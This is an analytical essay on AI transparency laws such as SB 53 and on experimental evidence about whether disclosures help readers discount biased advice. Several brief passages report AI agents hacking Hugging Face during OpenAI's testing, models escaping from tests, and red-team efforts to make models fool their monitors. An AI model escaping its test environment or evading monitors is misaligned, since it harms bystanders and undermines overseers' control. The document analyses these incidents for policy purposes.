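Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it passed, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would fit the Hugging Face break-in well, but it wouldn't cover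 a model that sabotaged only its own developer. A duty to monitor also doesn't by itself require developers to disclose anything to the public.

OpenAI had an interest in the answer. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, who warned that the new costs could form a "moat" against smaller competitors. Kimura added that the protections might still be needed. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that young companies often cannot absorb such costs. But the $500 million threshold would spare many small companies if California applied it to the new duties.

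OpenAI made its request near the end of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported that it wasn't clear whether the changes could pass in time. They probably didn't, since *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November 2026 report on how to implement SB 53, still listed getting the government enough information on serious incidents among the things California would need to do. The report also names contributors who have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports. Developers do not have to disclose comparable interests in their transparency reports.

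Reporting more incidents would help only after something had gone wrong. Charnock and colleagues want developers to describe their internal models routinely. They include any model that does privileged work, meaning work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, even if outsiders can use the model too. They point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information about these models developers should disclose or make public, and they propose questions in four areas:

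- **Capabilities:** how the models score on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, how they differ from the public models, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
- **Usage:** what tasks they do, whether they run without human steering for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** how the developer monitors the models, and whether it has tried to make them fool the monitors.
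- **Governance:** which uses it prohibits, who has access, and how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour.

Questions about usage seem the most valuable for judging the risk of losing control of a model. A model that works alone for days while experts review a tenth of the code poses a different problem from one that waits for approval every few minutes, but the developers of both could describe the risk as low.

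Charnock and colleagues cite an example of outside scrutiny in which a staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. To protect such details, Charnock and colleagues would give the public high-level summaries and let regulators and trusted third parties see the rest. They admit that this can't remove the risk to a developer's reputation, but argue that finding worrying uses is ultimately in the developer's interest. That gives a developer a good reason to look for problems but a weaker reason to disclose them, since it could fix them privately.

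### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose about the models that other products are built on. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and scored 13 of them out of 100. Each indicator specifies a piece of information and what a company must disclose to earn the point. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information themselves for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. They also gave companies a chance to clarify their practices and improve their disclosures.

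The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The companies changed less than these scores suggest. In 2023 the researchers used only information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added new companies, one of which, xAI, scored 14.

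But some of the fall was real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon lost between 2 and 6. A company may stop disclosing information that it used to disclose voluntarily, which is one of the better arguments for a legal duty to disclose.

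In the index, companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and what effects they have. SB 53 doesn't require any of these in a transparency report, so even perfect compliance would do little to improve disclosure in these areas. The EU's public summary does cover training data.

For catastrophic risk, the findings on evaluations matter more. Companies published many evaluations but often gave too little detail about their methods for others to repeat them, and only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the tests. Such overlap can make a model look safer than it is. If a developer trains a model to refuse 500 dangerous requests and then tests it on the same 500, the model may refuse them all but still answer other dangerous requests.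 A reader who sees only the 100 per cent refusal rate can't tell whether this is the case.

IBM scored 95 on the index, so a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, and business-focused companies scored consistently higher than the rest. Their customers may ask more questions, or the companies may have less to lose by answering. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are true.

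### When the required facts don't answer the question

A developer can publish everything a law requires and still leave people unable to protect themselves. Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies behind disclosure laws. Legislators assume that the required disclosures will serve the law's aims, that companies will disclose accurately, and that disclosure will change what developers do and what the public understands. When one of these assumptions fails, it leaves a gap in specification, enforcement or impact, respectively. Shen and colleagues study training data disclosure, chiefly under the EU's rules and California's AB 2013, rather than reports on catastrophic risk.

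A novelist may want to know whether a developer trained its model on her book. AB 2013 requires the developer to publish whether its data include anything under copyright, but almost every large collection of text does, so she learns nothing about her own book from the answer. She needs to be able to submit the book and get a yes or no, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to offer this. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represent a group of people needs a large random sample or the whole data set, because a description isn't enough to check this.

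The novelist also can't check what the developer tells her. A model may have learned from her book without ever reproducing a passage of it, so its failure to reproduce one is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the book. A developer that admits to using copyrighted data may be sued, and Shen and colleagues argue that it may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. A developer that describes a danger in detail might face a similar problem if it expects someone to sue over that danger later.

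Food labels, a favourite model for AI transparency, have also been inaccurate. Shen and colleagues report that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet the agencies responsible for food labels later abandoned random checks. An outsider would find it much harder to check how thoroughly a developer searched for a dangerous ability than to measure the vitamins in a carton of juice, which anyone with a laboratory can do.

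SB 53 also has a specification gap. California's legislators wrote that mandatory reporting was necessary to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information", but the law requires only summaries of risk assessments and their results. To judge whether a developer was right to call a risk low, an outside expert would need to know at least what the testers tried, how long they tried, what help they gave the model and what happened. Developers may volunteer these details, but the index suggests that many do not.

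### How people read silence

Readers could make up for some of these omissions by treating silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin tested whether people do this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A second participant then guessed the number. Guessers earned more for closer guesses, while senders earned more for higher ones. In theory, only senders with a 1 should stay silent, a result known as unravelling.

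In practice, senders revealed high numbers and hid low ones, and guessers who saw no number guessed too high. Suppose senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, so hidden numbers average 1.5, but guessers assume 2.5. A sender with a 2 then does better by hiding it. Senders seem to have understood that silence helped them, since their beliefs about how people would guess were accurate on average. Guessers remained too trusting unless they received repeated feedback.

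Readers of transparency reports are worse off than the experiment's participants in two ways. The participants knew that there was a number and that the sender had seen it, but a reader may not know that a developer ran a particular test, or even that such a test is possible. Readers also get very little feedback on whether a developer has understated a risk. However, regulators and researchers have more expertise than the participants and may be warier.

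A statutory list shows readers what to look for, but it may make them less wary about everything else. A developer may lawfully leave an evaluator's fee or a break-in during testing out of its transparency report, so readers have no particular reason to wonder about either. Two developers could publish identical reports even if only one had a model that escaped during testing.

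## Whether readers understand a disclosure and discount correctly

Even when a transparency report is true and complete, readers may overlook part of it, misread it or correct for the developer's interest by the wrong amount. Researchers have tested how people handle disclosures in tasks with known right answers, using loans, jars of coins, house prices and small prizes. Nobody can yet check a reader's response to a developer's risk rating against a right answer, so most of the evidence for frontier AI is indirect.

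### Whether people understand what they are told

The US federal housing department proposed that mortgage brokers tell borrowers what lenders paid them. Lacko and Pappalardo, two economists at the Federal Trade Commission, tested this disclosure in a study the commission published in 2004. They showed loan offers to more than 500 people who had recently taken out a mortgage, but only some saw the broker's compensation. When the broker had the cheaper loan, people who saw his compensation were more likely to choose the expensive one. They were also less likely to choose the broker's loan when both loans cost the same.

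The proposal applied to brokers but not to lenders who dealt with borrowers directly, so only the broker's offer came with a warning. If a broker's loan costs $6,000 in fees and interest over the first few months, including the $3,000 that the lender pays the broker, and a bank's loan costs $6,500, the broker's loan is $500 cheaper. But a borrower who mistakenly adds the $3,000 a second time will think it is $2,500 more expensive. Robertson similarly found that disclosure may hurt people when the advice was sound.

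AI developers could face a similar problem. A developer that voluntarily disclosed what it paid its evaluators might look more compromised than a competitor that paid the same but did not disclose it. A law that required both to publish the figure would remove that disadvantage.

People can also understand a disclosure and not be concerned by it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90 per cent of patients had little or no worry about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. Some people take a disclosure as a sign of honesty. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, tested whether telling people that a disclosure is legally required counters this. Their participants read an email from an insurance agent who recommended one of two identical car insurance policies, saying that insurer had better customer service. Participants discounted the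 recommendation when the agent disclosed a higher commission on that policy. They discounted it more, and trusted him less, when he added that the law required him to disclose it.

A developer could easily copy the remedy by stating at the top of its transparency report that the law requires the report. But the experiment can't show whether people discounted by the right amount, because the policies were identical, so a participant lost nothing by ignoring the agent completely.

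### Why a warning doesn't undo bad advice

To measure whether people discount advice correctly, an experimenter needs to know the true answer and how far the advice departs from it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) used jars of coins for this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full design and results.

The researchers recruited 147 students and assigned each to be an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the jar's value. Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and some of their estimators were told this in a line of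 large bold type. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

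Disclosure made the estimators less accurate and reduced their earnings by about a fifth. Advisers raised their suggestions by $4 when they had to disclose, perhaps because they expected estimators to discount the advice or felt they had given fair warning. Estimators moved further from the advice, but by less than $2.50 on average.

The average guess after disclosure was only two cents from the truth, but an accurate average doesn't show that individual readers guessed well. If one person guesses $12 and another $24 for an $18 jar, their average is exactly right even though each is wrong by $6. An accurate average might help a regulator who could combine hundreds of readers' judgements, but a reader making a decision has only her own judgement to use.

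The fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the increase in discounting missed it by more. Students also tended to undervalue the jars, so discounting inflated advice, though sensible, could make their guesses less accurate. When Cain measured guesses against what the unconflicted advisers thought the jars were worth, the average error was still larger with disclosure, at $6.20 compared with $4.52 without it.

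*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports the second study, which used four houses near the university instead of coins. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. This time there were 261 participants, and each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses. Estimators had a photograph, a map and details such as floor area. Advisers also had recent sale prices and tax valuations, and those who had to disclose wrote the statement by hand.

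Unconflicted advisers suggested about $204,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,000 when they did not disclose their interest and $255,000 when they did. Estimators discounted the advice significantly after disclosure, which tended to bring their answers closer to the truth, but they still earned less than estimators whose advisers had disclosed nothing.

In both studies disclosure changed the advice as well as the response to it, so part of the harm came from worse advice. Another experiment, which Cain ran with Moore but hadn't written up separately, kept the advice fixed. They asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high, and others that it came from someone trying to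 make them answer too low, that it was random, or that its source might have had a motive. The suggested figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from a number they have seen and don't adjust far enough away from it. This is a problem for the third premise because it can happen even when people know the adviser's motive. A reader who sees the word "low" at the top of a risk assessment may anchor on it too, even if she knows who wrote it. But a word is vaguer than a number, and these experiments don't show how strongly a word would affect her judgment.

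### Following advice that one distrusts

People may also distrust advice and take it anyway. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh for the first experiment in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013). They paired each adviser with a stranger, who had to choose between two dice, each with its own list of prizes. In an earlier test, 98 per cent of people preferred the prizes on die A, and they would have paid about $30 for all of them, compared with $11 for those on die B. The stranger could see both lists, so she knew as much about the prizes as the adviser did.

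Some advisers got a roll of their own only if the chooser took die B, and most of these advisers recommended die B. Among choosers who received that recommendation, 53 per cent followed it when advisers hid their interest (the researchers' 2011 summary gives 52) and 81 per cent when advisers disclosed it. Choosers who received the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. A second experiment offered better prizes, including a $50 voucher, and the gap was wider, with 36 per cent following the recommendation without disclosure and 82 per cent with it.

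These choosers noticed the disclosure and understood it well enough to lose trust. They followed the advice because refusing had become awkward, as later experiments showed by changing the social situation:

- When a third party disclosed the conflict instead of the adviser, 52 per cent followed the bad advice, compared with 84 per cent when the adviser disclosed it in person.
- When choosers knew about the conflict and knew that the adviser was unaware of this, 47 per cent complied. When the adviser knew that they had been told, 72 per cent did. When the adviser told them himself, 92 per cent did.
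- When choosers decided in front of the adviser after a disclosure, 88 per cent complied at first, but only 50 per cent stuck with die B once he had left and they could change their minds.

Most readers of a transparency report are alone, and the developer will never know what they concluded, so the rise to 81 per cent is weak evidence about them. It is more relevant to a purchasing manager who hears about a model from a salesperson, or to an official who meets the same company's staff every month. Privacy didn't remove the whole effect, though. Among choosers who made their only decision after the adviser had left, 59 per cent followed bad advice with disclosure and 15 per cent without it. However, those choosers knew that the adviser would later find out whether he had earned a voucher.

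### Experiments in which disclosure did better

Disclosure has worked better in other experiments. In 2009 Church and Kuang found that it reduced bias when investors could penalize advisers for bad advice. Koch and Schmidt also found a reduction when recipients saw how earlier advice had turned out and advisers could build a reputation over many rounds. Ismayilov and Potters found in 2013 that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. Their null result suggests that the harm in the coin-jar study depends on the setting and doesn't follow from disclosure itself.

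In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another experiment with jars of coins, this time giving advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Advisers in the original studies also had no chance to give up their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein later found that some advisers will give it up if they would otherwise have to disclose it.

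Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments favourable to disclosure made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt gave their advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, and many advisers suggested figures outside it. When the true value was revealed after the round, the recipient could often see that the adviser had lied, and a disclosure in the next round reminded her of this. In the coin-jar study, by contrast, an adviser who said $24 for an $18 jar was still within the range he had been given and might have believed his estimate.

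Church and Kuang's penalties had a similar advantage, because they did not depend on the investor noticing anything wrong. If an investor chose to start the process, the experimental system penalized any adviser whose figure fell outside the true range. Church and Kuang acknowledged that outside the laboratory it may be hard to tell a biased adviser from an unlucky one, which would weaken the threat of a penalty.

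Cain helped design the experiments that he and Banker are defending, so he has an interest in the outcome. But Church and Kuang themselves concede the point about penalties. Cain's own studies provide weaker evidence about learning. Participants in the coin-jar study received feedback in only three rounds, and the feedback didn't improve their earnings, but Cain accepts that they might have learned to correct for the bias over a much longer series.

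Transparency reports contain claims like those in each kind of experiment. A developer might report that its model refused 98 per cent of the dangerous requests in a public test. If outsiders run the same test on the same version of the model and it refuses only 80 per cent, they have caught the developer in a false claim, much as Koch and Schmidt's recipients caught their advisers. Customers can remember the discrepancy, and a regulator can ask the developer to explain it. But a developer that calls the remaining risk acceptable is like the adviser who says $24, because nobody can show that it didn't believe what it said.

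### When a second opinion helps

Readers might find it easier to discount a conflicted judgement if they had an impartial one beside it. In one of the 2011 experiments, people with a single conflicted adviser took his advice almost at face value, whether or not he had disclosed the conflict. People with two advisers, only one of them conflicted, gave his advice less weight. When Loewenstein and colleagues looked at these results more closely, they found that disclosure seemed to work only when four conditions held together:

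1. The recipient knew that the unbiased advice was unbiased.
2. The recipient knew that the biased advice came from a conflicted source.
3. The conflicted advice was clearly biased.
4. Both pieces of advice arrived at the same time.

A developer could meet three of these conditions by printing an independent evaluator's rating beside its own and stating plainly what each stood to gain. An independent review published a month after the release would fail the fourth, because readers would already have settled on the developer's rating. The evaluator would also have to be as independent as the report implied.

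The third condition is the hardest to meet. If a developer calls a model's risk "low" after an evaluator has watched it write working instructions for a weapon, readers will see the bias. If the developer says "low" and the evaluator says "moderate", readers may attribute the difference to honest disagreement, and they may well be right. A second opinion therefore helps least against small distortions, which are the kind a well-meaning but conflicted assessor is most likely to produce.

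### What it takes to discount a "low risk" rating

In Crawford and Sobel's model of advice, the listener knows exactly how biased the expert is, but a reader of a transparency report has to work this out. To discount a "low risk" rating properly, she would need to know the direction and strength of the developer's bias. A track record or a comparison with another assessor could help her estimate the strength.

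The direction is usually clear, but the strength matters just as much. In an invented population of models, one in ten is dangerous, and developers differ in how readily they call a model's risk "low":

| Developer's habit | Safe models it rates "low" | Dangerous models it rates "low" | Chance that a model rated "low" is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impartial | 95% | 20% | 2.3% |
| Leans towards release | 99% | 60% | 6.3% |
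| Rates everything "low" | 100% | 100% | 10% |

A reader who knows only that the developer leans towards release can rule out the first row, but the right answer could still be anywhere from just above 2.3 per cent to 10 per cent. Financial disclosures wouldn't narrow this range much, because they show why a head of safety might lean towards release but not how many dangerous models she would let through as a result.

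A track record would help if it were long and the mistakes came to light. Suppose the developer has rated 20 models "low" and any dangerous ones among them would have been discovered by now. An impartial developer would have a clean record, with none of the 20 found dangerous, about 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 27 per cent for one that leaned towards release as in the table. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of impartiality, because an impartial developer is only a little more than twice as likely to have one. In practice some dangerous models may never be discovered, which would make the evidence even weaker.

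Comparing totals wouldn't reveal much either, because out of 20 models, the impartial assessor would rate 17 or 18 "low" on average and the biased one 19. Readers would learn more from the few models on which two assessors disagreed, if both published their reasons. For example, if the developer's testers had spent an afternoon on a danger that the outside assessor studied for three weeks, an expert could judge which rating to believe without guessing at anyone's motives.

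A reader with none of this could ignore the rating and assume the original 10 per cent. That protects her from a developer that rates everything "low", but it also throws away the information in an honest developer's rating. If most readers did the same, a developer would gain nothing with them by being careful. The third premise fails here too, because these readers would discount too much.

### Contributors who changed jobs

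Readers may find it still harder to discount a source when they can't tell which way it is biased. The notes on contributors in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues, are an example. Of the thirteen writers, one is now at Anthropic, one at California's Office of Emergency Services and two at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. One of the five advisory group members is now at OpenAI.

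These notes are short and easy to understand, but discounting correctly for what they disclose is harder. Someone about to join a developer might prefer lighter duties, or duties that would burden a smaller competitor more. Someone about to join the state agency might want it to have more power. A funder that supports work on AI safety might attract people who already wanted stricter rules. These leanings could partly cancel out, and the notes omit who drafted which chapter and when anyone began to discuss a new job. According to the notes, the contributors who went to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state agency had completed their work before they moved, so there may have been no conflict of interest at the time.

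A reader would do better to ask who gains from each recommendation than to discount the whole report by a fixed amount because its notes name a developer. The report describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own ways of managing risk, which developers are likely to welcome. But it also recommends that the government check companies' claims and receive enough information about serious incidents, which would burden developers somewhat and give the state agency more to do.

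The writers' later jobs hardly matter where the report describes the law, since anyone can check the description against the statute. They matter more where the report discusses how detailed a developer's framework should be, because the statute leaves a lot of room on that question and Anthropic and OpenAI have a direct stake in it. There, a careful reader would look for an argument from someone without such ties. She can do this because the report gives its reasoning. If it had given only a one-word verdict, as a risk rating does, the notes would have made her uneasy, but she wouldn't have known what to do about it.

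### Labels in a market for AI systems

Disclosing facts about a product spares readers some of this guesswork. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how well people use such facts when choosing between AI systems of unknown quality. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, then learned whether the answer was right.

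Good systems were right about 90 per cent of the time and bad ones about 15 per cent. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label. The label showed a high score for every good system, but also for a third of the bad ones, which did well in tests and then failed on new cases. The researchers also varied how many of the ten systems were bad, without telling participants the number.

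| Bad systems out of ten | Systems with a high score | Chance that a high-scoring system is bad | Extra correct answers per ten decisions with labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 good, 1 bad | 12.5% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 good, 2 bad | 33% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 good, 3 bad | 75% | No clear improvement |

The labels helped a good deal in the first two markets, even though they left out half of what mattered. Participants used them to avoid bad systems and did not become more willing to rely on AI in general. A low score always meant a bad system, so anyone could act on it without thinking about probabilities.

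A high score was harder to interpret because its meaning depended on how many systems in the market were bad. When nine in ten were bad, someone who picked a high-scoring system at random would have been right about a third of the time, while the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55 per cent of the time. The best policy was therefore to ignore the AI systems, yet participants with labels or no information delegated about a third of their decisions to them. They had underestimated how many systems were bad, and their beliefs didn't improve much with experience. When only three in ten were bad, they overestimated the number.

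Readers of risk ratings face the same difficulty with less help. Participants in the experiment got feedback after every decision and could compare ten systems on one scale, whereas readers get hardly any feedback, and "low" at one company may not mean what it means at another. The experiment also had no sellers trying to influence anyone. The findings suggest that a few results measured the same way for every model would help readers more than a long account in each developer's own terms, as long as a bad result reliably identified a bad model.

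Thirty of the participants were in the market with nine bad systems but had complete information, including the quality of the data behind each system, so they could identify the good one every time. They averaged about three more correct answers in ten than people with no information. But they used the good system for only 58 per cent of their decisions and made the rest themselves. If they had used it throughout, they would have got about five more answers right out of thirty. Erlei and colleagues suggest they may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI.

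## Whether recipients can act on what they learn

The fourth premise is that recipients have a better option and can take it, and the fifth is that the discloser loses something when they do. A borrower who works out that her broker favours the expensive lender is no better off until she gets a loan from someone else, and the broker has no reason to change until he loses clients like her. Both premises seem to hold for restaurants that have to display a hygiene grade, which is why disclosure researchers so often cite that example. Customers put much less pressure on AI developers, so the case for transparency reports depends mainly on employees, watchdogs and regulators.

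### When disclosure changes what sellers do

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of 18 disclosure policies, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe a successful policy as a cycle. A seller publishes a fact, and buyers use it to decide what to buy. The seller sees its sales change, works out why and improves the product. The cycle often fails, and Shen and colleagues, summarizing the book, attribute many of the failures to poor information and to loopholes that sellers find.

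Fung, Graham and Weil argue that effective disclosure policies fit into decisions people already make. Buyers see the information when they are choosing, in a form they can use without studying it. Car buyers see a fuel consumption sticker in the showroom, but only people who look for a report in a government archive will find it. Sellers also need a way to notice how buyers respond. A shop that loses a tenth of its customers will find out within weeks, but it may attribute the loss to something else, such as the weather, unless something connects the loss to what it disclosed.

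A disclosure requirement may also weaken over the years, even if it works. A few sellers bear its cost, while the benefit is spread thinly over thousands of buyers, so the sellers have a stronger motive to lobby.

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades fit this account well. From January 1998, county inspectors gave each restaurant a card for its window, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Diners could read the card at the door and eat elsewhere if they didn't like the grade. Owners could see the empty tables that evening, and they knew from the inspector's list of faults what to fix.

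In a 2003 study of the results, Phillip Leslie and Ginger Jin found that inspection scores had risen, diners had begun to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by about 20 per cent. Diners' switch to cleaner restaurants didn't fully explain the fall in admissions, so Jin and Leslie concluded that kitchens had become cleaner.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and one of Shen's co-authors, challenged the finding on illness in 2019 with Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader. A very large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began, so admissions would probably have fallen anyway. When they applied the original method to other southern California counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. Their criticism does not rule out that diners responded to the cards, and the evidence that they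 did is better than the evidence that fewer people fell ill. The higher scores are also hard to interpret, because an inspector may be reluctant to give a restaurant 89 when 90 would earn it an A.

Even if Jin and Leslie were right about everything, restaurant hygiene grades would be a poor precedent for transparency reports, because a public inspector awards the grades and the restaurant only has to display them. Transparency reports are closer to what diners would get if restaurants wrote their own hygiene standards, inspected their own kitchens and posted a summary on their websites.

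### Why most disclosure requirements disappoint

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* and the later book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails and that better drafting won't fix it. They say that most people don't want to make most of the decisions that disclosures are supposed to improve, and that many can't follow the forms. Even if each form were short and clear, people would receive far too many, because legislators consider each new requirement as if it were the only one. Legislators keep adding requirements anyway because a disclosure law costs the public budget almost nothing and lets them show that they have responded to a problem.

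Shen and colleagues report that American home loan borrowers face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do not curb predatory lending. AI transparency reports could also overwhelm their readers. If a business relied on four developers, each releasing six models a year with a 150-page report per model, it would have 3,600 pages to read annually.

Richard Craswell, another law professor, replied that critics often use the wrong test when they ask whether individual readers understand a form and choose better. Disclosure can also work by changing what sellers offer, even if not every buyer reads it. If a hotel can't tell which guests will check the cleaning record, it has to clean every room to keep the ones who do. The same could be true of a developer that sells one model to everybody, since safeguards added to keep a few demanding customers would protect the rest too. But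 those customers would need to bring in enough revenue to justify the expense and care about the risks that matter to everyone else.

Ryan Bubb, reviewing the book, argues that the best design for disclosure is still an open question. A single letter grade in a restaurant window may work where fifty forms fail. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that complicated subjects can be simplified without losing what matters. Catastrophic risk is a hard case for their critics, because someone grading a model with a single letter would have to decide how much a strong safeguard makes up for a dangerous ability. If the developer decides, the grade has the same weakness as the developer's own "low risk" rating.

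Shen and colleagues accept much of the criticism but would write disclosures for professional readers, such as journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can explain them to everyone else. This answers the objection that ordinary people won't read the reports. But people who learn from an expert that a developer's testing was poor still need a way to act on it.

### Why a warned customer may stay

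A company that uses an AI model to answer customers' emails might learn from a researcher that the developer spent only an afternoon testing whether the model could carry out cyberattacks. Even if the company believes the researcher and thinks the developer was reckless, it might have good reasons to do nothing.

A customer who wants to act on a disclosure would first look for a better developer, and there may not be one. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. If he is right, a customer who leaves OpenAI because its agents escape from tests will meet the same problem elsewhere. Shen and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about training data. If every model that writes news well has learned from copyrighted articles,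 a customer who objects to this has no comparable model to switch to.

Customers also have little time to act on a transparency report. A developer can publish the report on the day it releases the model, and a customer that has built a product around the previous version may need months to test a competitor's model as a replacement. By then, both developers may have released newer models. Comparing the developers also takes expertise, and the customer will get little feedback on whether it chose well. A diner who falls ill after eating at a restaurant with a C hygiene grade, by contrast, has some reason to suspect the kitchen.

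The largest obstacle is that most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage in the United States over the next year. The expected damage is $50 million, or about 15 cents for each resident. Someone who pays $20 a month for the model might cancel on principle, but she has no self-interested reason to. An expected loss of 15 cents is too small to make her give up the model, and cancelling would barely reduce it because other people would go on using the model.

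OpenAI's test harmed Hugging Face as a bystander, not as a buyer of the model. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice argues that people who rely on computers connected to the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Customers could not have spared them that expense by choosing one model over another.

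The fifth premise also fails easily, because the share of revenue a developer loses is the product of several fractions. Suppose a developer earns $12 billion a year and its report reveals a weak safeguard. A fifth of its revenue comes from customers who hear about the weakness, and a quarter of that fifth comes from customers with an equally good alternative. If half of those customers leave, the developer loses 2.5 per cent of its revenue, or $300 million. If strengthening the safeguard before release would have cost $500 million in delayed sales, the developer still did better by releasing early. If only a fiftieth of its revenue came from customers who heard the news, the loss would be $30 million.

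The developer may lose less than that. If its competitors have similar problems and publish similar reports, some of their customers will leave too, and a few will switch to this developer. Every developer could lose 2.5 per cent of its customers to the others and finish the year with the same revenue.

### What each recipient can do

Some recipients have more power than a customer, and some can act before the model is on sale.

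| Recipient | What it can do | When | Cost to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | Cancel a subscription or switch models | After release | A few hundred dollars a year at most subscription prices |
| Business customer | Ask questions, negotiate terms, buy elsewhere | Before signing or renewing a contract | The value of the contract |
| Investor | Refuse new money, sell shares, press the board | Mainly at a funding round, if the company is private | Potentially billions of dollars |
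| Employee | Object, resign, or report a danger | Before or after release | Delay, lost expertise, perhaps an investigation |
| Researcher or journalist | Compare documents, repeat tests, publicize problems | Days or weeks after release | Embarrassment, and whatever others do in response |
| Regulator | Investigate, sue, seek penalties or a court order | Usually months after the event | Legal costs, penalties and ordered changes |
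| Member of the public | Complain, protest, vote | At any time, but with effect mostly at elections | Nothing directly, but possibly a new law |

Of the recipients, users have the least power over a developer. When a user cancels a $20-a-month subscription, the developer loses only $240 a year. A large boycott could still hurt, but somebody would have to organize it.

Business customers have more money and expertise. But a bank choosing a model will first ask whether it leaks account details or gives customers wrong answers. The bank has much less reason to ask whether the model would help a stranger make a biological weapon. Pressure from business customers should therefore improve disclosure about the risks they themselves face.

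Investors can impose the largest cost on a developer, but they want the profit that creates its conflict of interest. If a report shows that a developer has cut three months of testing and beaten its rivals to market, some investors will be pleased. They will object if they expect lawsuits or a disaster to reduce the value of their shares, but they can lose no more than those shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but its shareholders' expected loss is at most $500 million, so even perfectly informed investors who cared only about money would take into account at most a tenth of the expected harm.

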